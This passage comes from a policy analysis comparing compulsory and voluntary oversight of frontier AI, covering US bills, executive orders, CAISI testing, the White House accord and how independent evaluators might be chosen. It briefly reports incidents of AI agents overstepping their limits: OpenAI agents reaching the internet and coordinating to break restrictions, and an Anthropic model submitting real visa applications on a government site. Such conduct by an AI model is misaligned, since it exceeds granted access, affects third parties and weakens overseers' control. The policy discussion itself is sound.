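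The length of the pause is also uncertain. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, and one who wanted the pause to end could rush out weak rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to operate.

Several AI company employees support the bill. One is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These employees don't represent their companies, but unlike executives, they gain little from a law that would stop their employers' main work.

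### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by the beginning of December 2026:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Position in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | House Energy and Commerce Committee; revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release barred without Energy Department testing | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
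| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Committees in both houses |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal inspectors | Framework |

According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined AI package. Lieu also wanted his bill passed before the end of the year. Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders has said he will do so.

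Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which takes 60 votes, or a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump's executive order on AI rules out compulsory licensing before release. A suspension power doesn't require a licence, so the FRONTIER Act has a better chance than the bills that require one, but it would still need a good number of Republican votes.

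### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission, the EU's executive body, solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Article 55 requires its provider to test the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths.

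The Commission works through its AI Office and usually starts with documents, using Article 91 to demand information from the provider. If that information doesn't show whether the company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

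Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. To demand risk reduction, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but it needn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. Before requiring any measure, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments legally binding.

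Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for defying an order would reach that amount in 60 days. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

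The European procedure follows the sequence that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want, in which the agency decides first and the court reviews afterwards, but it is built more for investigation than for emergencies. It also applies to models on the European market, so it would be of little help against a dangerous model that a company used only inside its California offices. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, too new to show how well the whole process works, from a first request for documents to a court's judgment.

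### The case for letting an agency act first

An agency can act faster than a court that has to hear both sides, and a few days could matter if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. But an emergency power also needs good monitoring inside the companies, because acting quickly helps little if nobody has noticed the danger. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period begins only once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

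The accountability argument is that voters should be able to indirectly remove whoever makes a decision affecting millions of people. A Commerce Secretary answers to the president and can be questioned by Congress, while a judge serves for life and a company's board answers to shareholders. The FRONTIER Act supports this accountability by giving Congress a copy of each order within three days and requiring the Secretary to publish final orders. However, this accountability is better at punishing bad decisions than preventing them.

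The strongest reason to let an agency suspend a model itself is that some harms, such as a pandemic, can't be undone, whereas a company can restore a wrongly suspended model in a few weeks. A developer also couldn't pay for damage that exceeded the value of the whole company. This argument is convincing for very large harms but weaker for those near the bill's threshold, because suspending a model is expensive too.

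### Error, misuse and weak expertise

Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year from one model. A full 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue, and the bill offers no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. Customers who had built the model into their own work would also lose money, a problem that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises about the Kill Switch Act. These losses would be worth accepting to avoid a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage, but not a 10% chance of $1 billion. The bill doesn't direct the Secretary to make this comparison. It does allow partial orders, which helps because blocking one dangerous use would often cost far less than shutting down the model.

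Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president could press the Secretary to suspend a critic's model, and the company might wait 45 days for a judge to consider whether the evidence was sound. By then it could have lost its customers to a rival. Supporters can reply that the government already stopped Anthropic's models in June without any procedure designed for the purpose, so a law requiring written reasons, deadlines and a hearing would be an improvement. That is a good argument for the law, but it doesn't justify delaying court review for so long. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week while the order stays in force.

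The Secretary could also abuse the power by not using it. An assessor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to act. Since no other federal official could intervene on that ground, a company with friends in the administration might keep a dangerous model on sale. Requiring the Secretary to publish the reasons for rejecting a referral would make such favouritism harder.

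The bill's weakest point is expertise. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but needn't agree with him. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published relevant methods, so a department that published none could suspend a model for months without an assessment. The licensed assessors would supply some of the missing knowledge, but only about very large developers, while the power to suspend covers every frontier developer. Trahan's proposed office would help if Congress funded it well enough to hire people who can test a model themselves.

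## The case for voluntary review

The Trump administration prefers voluntary oversight. Government experts test models by agreement with developers, who promise to build their own controls and hire their own auditors. Six companies signed such promises at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

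Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined the White House meeting, and Senator Ted Cruz had already argued in 2025 against requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. These supporters have interests of their own. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

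### Why agreements might work better than rules

A law can keep an outdated test in use. Testers used to judge an AI system mainly by its final answer, but agents now carry out tasks with many steps. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checked only the booking would pass the agent even if it had made a huge mistake along the way. If Congress had required that check by law in 2024, developers might still have to run it today.

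Officials can revise an agreement without waiting for Congress. CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. But officials and companies could weaken a test as quickly as they could improve it, and a law that let an agency choose the tests would be nearly as flexible.

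Cooperation may also give testers better access. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see what the models can do without them. A company that resented a compulsory test might provide only what the law required and have its lawyers contest any further requests. Congress could require this kind of access by law, but it would be harder to require a company's engineers to be helpful.

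Trump's main argument is competition with China. In May he called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

How much a review slows a company depends on what its staff can do in the meantime. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and each waits 30 days for review. If staff can keep building the next model during the review, each release comes 30 days late but the delays don't add up, so the company's lead over a Chinese rival shrinks by 30 days in total. If they need each model to build the next and can't use it during the review, four generations take 120 days longer. These delays are a good reason to keep reviews short and let internal work continue, but a weaker reason to make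 reviews optional, because a company that volunteers for a 30-day review loses the same 30 days.

Finally, voluntary review gives officials no blocking power to abuse. This protects companies only if officials cannot pressure them in other ways, and the administration has already used export controls to stop Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary review: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

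The departments must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The public may wait longer. Because the test measures only hacking, it would not cover a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

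The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance. This stops officials from reading such a power into the order, but Congress could still create one.

A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days for the review. Trump delayed signing it after industry and Sacks objected, and the final version cut this to 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Ninety days would have been a long wait for developers, but the change also shows a weakness of voluntary schemes, since officials can only ask for what companies will accept.

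On August 4 officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees might have only limited access to it. If their access is limited, the administration has chosen the more burdensome kind of delay, in which staff can't use the model to build its successor.

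Lawyers and critics have questioned how voluntary this is. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the "significant institutional architecture" it builds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

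Thierer opposes heavy regulation, so his criticism is awkward for the administration. He is also largely right about the danger. A developer that fears export controls may not feel free to decline a review, and the order expressly gives nobody a right to sue the government. If officials held a company's model for 60 days instead of 30, the company could not rely on the order in court, although a separate contract might help.

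### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, including tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

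Five competing companies let officials examine valuable products though no law required it, which is the best evidence that voluntary review can be substantive. The government also gained experience it would need under any of the compulsory schemes.

CAISI's work has since become harder to judge because it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The agency also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the agency's staff to report informally to a White House office.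 This might bring the agency more money and attention, but critics worry that the White House could soften the agency's findings to please the industry.

Making review compulsory would not automatically fix any of these problems. Congress could order companies to submit models to an agency that still had no director and little money. But a law could require CAISI to publish its results, which it has evidently not kept doing under the present agreements.

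### The White House accord

The September 29 accord leaves less to the government and more to the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

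Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
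4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and how its models are tested. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a shift from the government scrutiny in the June order towards self-policing.

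On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Associated Press, 2026). The force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but it discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

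Its first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through it in tests between May and August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The state laws would probably not have required a report, because the applications injured nobody and posed no obvious risk of catastrophe. Voluntary reporting can cover the smaller failures that a law about mass casualties misses, provided the company notices them and chooses to report them.

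The force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence official on the force, is designing a system for reporting incidents, and NIST, the NSA and CISA have published voluntary practices for handling them. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and the force is considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Even Clayton, the administration's AI chief, seems to doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough when a model attacks someone else's website.

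The accord got its first deadlines on December 3. The six companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would implement their controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

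If the companies meet these dates, they will have hired auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and those auditors will check whether the controls work, which the Illinois compliance audit need not do. This is a real advantage of acting by agreement, but none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, whereas Illinois will require this.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

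Supporters of voluntary review also argue that binding rules help the companies that can most easily afford them. Whether this is true depends on which companies the rules cover. The table applies three sets of thresholds to four invented companies. Three of them have each trained a model using twice the computing power set as the threshold in the state laws, while the fourth, a startup, has used less than a third of that threshold.

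| Invented company | State laws | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $20 million yearly revenue, $150 million yearly AI spending | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Challenger: $60 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Exempt from most duties | Covered | Covered as "large" |
| Growing rival: $600 million revenue, $2 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Covered as "large" |
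| Leader: $30 billion revenue, $20 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Covered as "very large" |

The usual reply that small firms are exempt is therefore true of the startup, but it is true of the challenger only under the state laws. Exempting the challenger would also have a drawback, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns.

Suppose that auditors, lawyers and extra safety staff cost every covered company $10 million a year. The growing rival would spend about 1.7% of its revenue on them, some 50 times the leader's share of about 0.03%. Real costs would probably rise somewhat with company size, which would narrow the gap. And $10 million is only 0.5% of what the rival spends on AI, so it would hardly drive the company out of business.

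The rival takes in $50 million a month, so if a 30-day hold cost it a full month's sales, it would lose five times its yearly compliance bill. A leader forced to wait could keep selling its previous model to customers who already like it, but a challenger may be trying to launch its first competitive product. So the argument that oversight entrenches leading companies is much stronger against required approval or waiting periods than against disclosure and audits.

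A revenue threshold can also impose duties abruptly. Under the state laws, a company that earned $499 million last year would escape most duties and one that earned $501 million would not. On the invented figures, that last $2 million of revenue would bring $10 million of new costs. A fast-growing company would be unlikely to give up its growth to avoid those costs, but it might become more willing to sell itself to a larger company that already had the lawyers and auditors, in which case the rule would reduce competition. Congress could make the change more gradual by giving newly covered companies a year to comply, or by adding duties in stages as the FRONTIER Act does.

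A revenue test may exempt open-weight developers, because they often earn little from a model that anyone can download. The August framework appears to leave out open-weight models entirely, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Nolan reports that some people think this exclusion benefits companies trying to catch up, while others fear that customers will choose "government-approved" closed models instead.

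Voluntary review can entrench the leaders too. Officials presented the August framework to only a handful of companies, and the accord's six signatories will meet to write standards for the industry. Small developers can lobby against the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act because they can read it, but they can't object to thresholds in a voluntary framework they haven't seen.

### When a company would rather not take part

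A developer can leave any of these arrangements when they start to hurt its business. It will be most tempted to leave when testers find a serious problem, because a fix might take months while a rival launches. The Associated Press notes that the big companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, and thezvi has complained that the labs have not provided all the access they promised. This is evidence of incomplete access, but neither source names a developer that refused a CAISI test or withdrew from one.

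The voluntary arrangements have gaps in membership. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five developers with testing agreements in May. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. A compulsory scheme would cover both companies if they met its thresholds.

Concern for their reputation could keep companies from leaving voluntary review. A bank might refuse to buy a model whose developer had skipped a government test. But the bank would have to know about the skipped test, and the administration has kept the framework secret, CAISI has stopped publishing reports, and the accord lets companies keep their audits private. Without a new law, the administration could publish which models developers had submitted, when they submitted them, and whether the testers had finished. It could also refuse to buy untested models, as OpenAI has proposed.

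Governments can also withdraw from voluntary review. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump abolished Biden's safety review early in 2025 and introduced a similar one 17 months later. Any president can change or drop the present arrangements just as easily.

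Voluntary reviews also do not exempt companies from compulsory rules, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois still apply. Only Congress could replace those laws with a purely voluntary system, and the administration's allies are about to lose control of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in how more than half of voters chose.

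## Who should do the reviewing

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI staff would test each frontier model before release, and private organisations would check the developer between releases. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on government-licensed private assessors. Anthropic would also start with private evaluators, but it says in its June framework that "ideally" a government agency could do their work, and might eventually replace them.

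| Question | Government tests models | Government licenses private evaluators | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer | Taxpayers for CAISI's tests, the developer for its yearly audit |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The agency assigns its own staff | The developer, from those with a licence | CAISI before release, the developer for its audit |
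| Who sees classified material? | Agency staff with clearances | The bill makes no provision for assessors to see it | CAISI's staff |
| Who sees trade secrets? | Agency staff, as far as the law or an agreement allows | The assessor, and officials on request | CAISI's staff and private assessors |
| Who checks the checker? | Congress, its auditors and the courts | The under secretary, who can revoke a licence | CAISI certifies assessors, and Congress oversees CAISI |

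### What a government tester would need

CAISI has a weak legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, and Congress has not established it by statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could therefore shrink or close it. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, its $10 million budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

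Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is much larger. In 2025 it had annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It has no statute of its own either, and developers give it access voluntarily.

Congress has considered closing this gap. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years. That is ten times CAISI's present yearly budget. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has no such funding and leaves most of the technical work to private assessors.

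Khan questions that choice. Governments usually bring in private assessors when officials have too much work, as with the security checks on cloud services that federal agencies buy. But she counts only about five frontier labs. Even the combined list of companies that have CAISI testing agreements or signed the White House accord has only seven names, including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. She argues that with so few developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

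A rough calculation supports her. If each of seven companies needed a review every six months, and each review occupied six people for three months, the 14 reviews a year would take 21 person-years of work, which a 40-person agency could manage. If the agency also had to test 30 new models a year, with the same effort for each, the total would rise to 66 person-years. The British institute has enough technical staff for that, but a 40-person CAISI would be too small.

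A regulator will need more than money to find qualified reviewers. Khan thinks the main shortage is of experts, because testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Most of these experts work for AI companies, which pay far more than the government. An agency that recruits them will have reviewers who examine their former employers and may want to return to them. Khan recommends recusal rules and waiting periods, neither of which OpenAI's blueprint specifies.

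Under government testing, a president can also put pressure on the officials who write the findings, a problem that private testing is meant to avoid. CAISI has recently lost two directors and stopped publishing its safety reports. A statute could give the director a fixed term, require publication, and let Congress's auditors see the full results. No design takes politics out entirely, because someone has to appoint the director.

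### Civilian or intelligence lead

The June 2026 executive order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in reviewing models, but OpenAI wants the civilian CAISI in charge.

The NSA already has secure buildings, staff who break into computer systems for a living, and classified knowledge of what foreign attackers can do. A civilian tester without that knowledge might not recognise that a model had found something new. The same is true of biological weapons, where the most important details may be classified.

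But the NSA also exploits software flaws for espionage. If a model under review found a serious flaw in a common operating system, the agency might prefer to keep it secret, even though the public would benefit from a fix. The US government already has a process for weighing those interests, but an agency with a stake in the answer is a poor choice to run the tests. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outside scientists can't criticise a classified test of whether a model is deceptive. And an intelligence agency has no special skill in judging whether a model will escape its developer's control.

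These are good reasons to put a civilian agency in charge and have it publish everything it safely can, with cleared staff running the classified tests. Khan objects on practical grounds that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies do not exist in usable form. She thinks getting classified information to the testers may be harder than gathering it. OpenAI's plan would therefore need Congress to order the security agencies to cooperate, and probably to set them deadlines.

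### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark. Clark was OpenAI's policy director when they published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in 2019, and he co-founded Anthropic two years later. Hadfield has advised OpenAI, so both had ties to a company that would have been a customer in the market they proposed.

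In one proposed scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators whose methods look capable of achieving it, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete for clients, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. The government supervises them and withdraws the licence of any regulator that doesn't achieve the outcome.

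A private regulator can pay market salaries and change its tests without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act is meant to allow this flexibility. It lets applicants propose their own tests and methods, and requires the under secretary to revoke a licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete.

The scheme works best where failures are frequent enough to count. Officials can compare crash rates after a few million miles of driving, but nobody can rank AI evaluators by how many catastrophes they have prevented. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of a year without one is about 95%, so even a useless evaluator would usually have a perfect record. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary revoke a licence before any disaster, on finding that a verified model was inadequately protected. But that requires officials who can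 judge the model themselves, and the market was supposed to supply that skill.

The market would also be very small. Khan says a pool of auditors qualified to examine frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". METR and Apollo Research, two small specialist organisations, have tested unreleased models from more than one developer. A generous list might include a dozen evaluators, many of which test for only one danger. None has a federal licence, since no law has created one. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of licensed assessors and whether they can meet demand.

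With so few buyers, an evaluator takes a financial risk by upsetting any of them. If three evaluators shared five clients equally, losing one client would cost an evaluator 60% of its income. The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, yet their fees would come from that industry. The Act forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the findings, but it doesn't forbid this for the licensed assessors who judge whether safeguards are adequate. The under secretary could and should add such a ban through the conflict-of-interest rules.

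Anthropic's October draft keeps the private evaluators but omits the licence. This is an odd choice, because an Anthropic co-founder helped design a market that depends on a licence.

### Evaluator shopping

Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If an agency assigns one of them at random, the flaw has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer can quietly consult all five and hire the one that finds the least, the flaw gets through if any one of them misses it, so the chance rises to 67% even when all five are honest.

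Random assignment removes that advantage, but it doesn't make the evaluators any better, so it wouldn't help if all five were careless. It also works poorly when only one or two organisations can do the job, and evaluators who are reassigned constantly will spend much of their time learning how each company works. Assignments of two or three years might be a fair compromise. An agency could also require a developer to disclose every evaluator it had approached.

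Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and the government would hire the evaluators, so no company could punish a critical report by withholding the next fee. A fund of $100 million a year would cost five developers an average of $20 million each, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. An official would have to control the fund, because if the companies ran it together, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Hassabis's proposed standards body would have the same problem because the industry would supply most of its money.

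In June, Anthropic proposed both remedies as possibilities rather than firm requirements. It also suggested waiting periods before evaluators could take jobs with developers. In the October statement that thezvi reproduced, Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators based on its experience with them.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who pays

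The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid those auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

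The researchers divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common type of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

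The trial shows that an auditor's independence depends heavily on who hires and pays them, even when the law requires honesty. Because the trial changed several things at once, it doesn't show how well random assignment or central payment would have worked alone. Anyone copying the reform should probably copy all of it, including the repeat measurements.

The comparison with pollution audits works well for factual questions about an AI company, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or limited access to its model weights. These questions have definite answers that a second auditor could check. The comparison works less well for judging whether a model is safe. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will deceive its developer. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions,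 so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either had given in to pressure.

The FRONTIER Act already includes a version of the repeat measurement. It would let the under secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But developers would still choose and pay their assessors, which the Gujarat reform stopped factories from doing.

### Aircraft certification before the 737 MAX crashes

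The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that delegating tasks to Boeing employees had weakened the FAA's oversight. About 1,500 employees worked in the Boeing unit that did this work, while the FAA office supervising them had roughly 45 staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees with this delegated authority reported potential undue pressure.

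In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also found that at least four of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but that none of them reported it to the agency. In 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it.

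Officials were divided on delegation itself. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found that the system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. Commercial flying had become extremely safe under this system, which is strong evidence that delegation can work. When Congress reformed certification that December, it kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could represent the agency.

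The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing employed its representatives, whereas a licensed assessor would work for a separate organisation. The pressure on an assessor should be weaker, though one with only two clients might still feel it strongly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the government and the company at the same time, which addresses the kind of silence seen over the simulator test.

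The FAA's ignorance of MCAS is the closer parallel. An agency that delegates most of its technical work gradually loses the ability to notice when that work is bad. The FAA could at least fall back on decades of engineering standards, but an Office of AI Security would start with none and could depend on its assessors from the first day.

### Dividing the work

OpenAI's mixture avoids some of this because CAISI would test models itself and set the methods for private assessors. OpenAI also wants CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations, which would help with the shortage. But Khan warns that whoever awards grants influences which methods survive. She considers a mixture reasonable if the number of models and internal uses grows.

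A sensible division would have the government run the classified tests and repeat a random sample of assessments, while private evaluators do the continuous work inside companies. On the earlier assumptions, repeating three of the 14 half-yearly reviews would take only 4.5 person-years. Even a small CAISI could do that, provided it chose the sample and the law guaranteed it the same access as the private evaluator.

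When a government agency and private assessors share the reviewing, each can assume that the other has checked something. In OpenAI's plan, CAISI tests the model before release while private assessors look at internal use, so both could miss a danger that begins in the laboratory and continues in the product. One of them has to be responsible for the overall judgment, and it should be the agency, because the public can hold it to account.

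### Should federal rules replace state ones?

A federal reviewer would work alongside three states that have their own frontier AI laws. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, with states keeping their role in other areas, such as protecting children.

In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane said he modelled "reverse federalism", his plan for states to pass matching laws, on data privacy. Technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical privacy laws in many states while Congress passed nothing, and privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken the California and New York AI laws, but that he was pleasantly surprised it had backed compulsory audits in Illinois.

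OpenAI's support for state action has limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois instead. A company might prefer identical state laws because they are easier to follow or because they keep any state from requiring more, and OpenAI's request is consistent with either reason.

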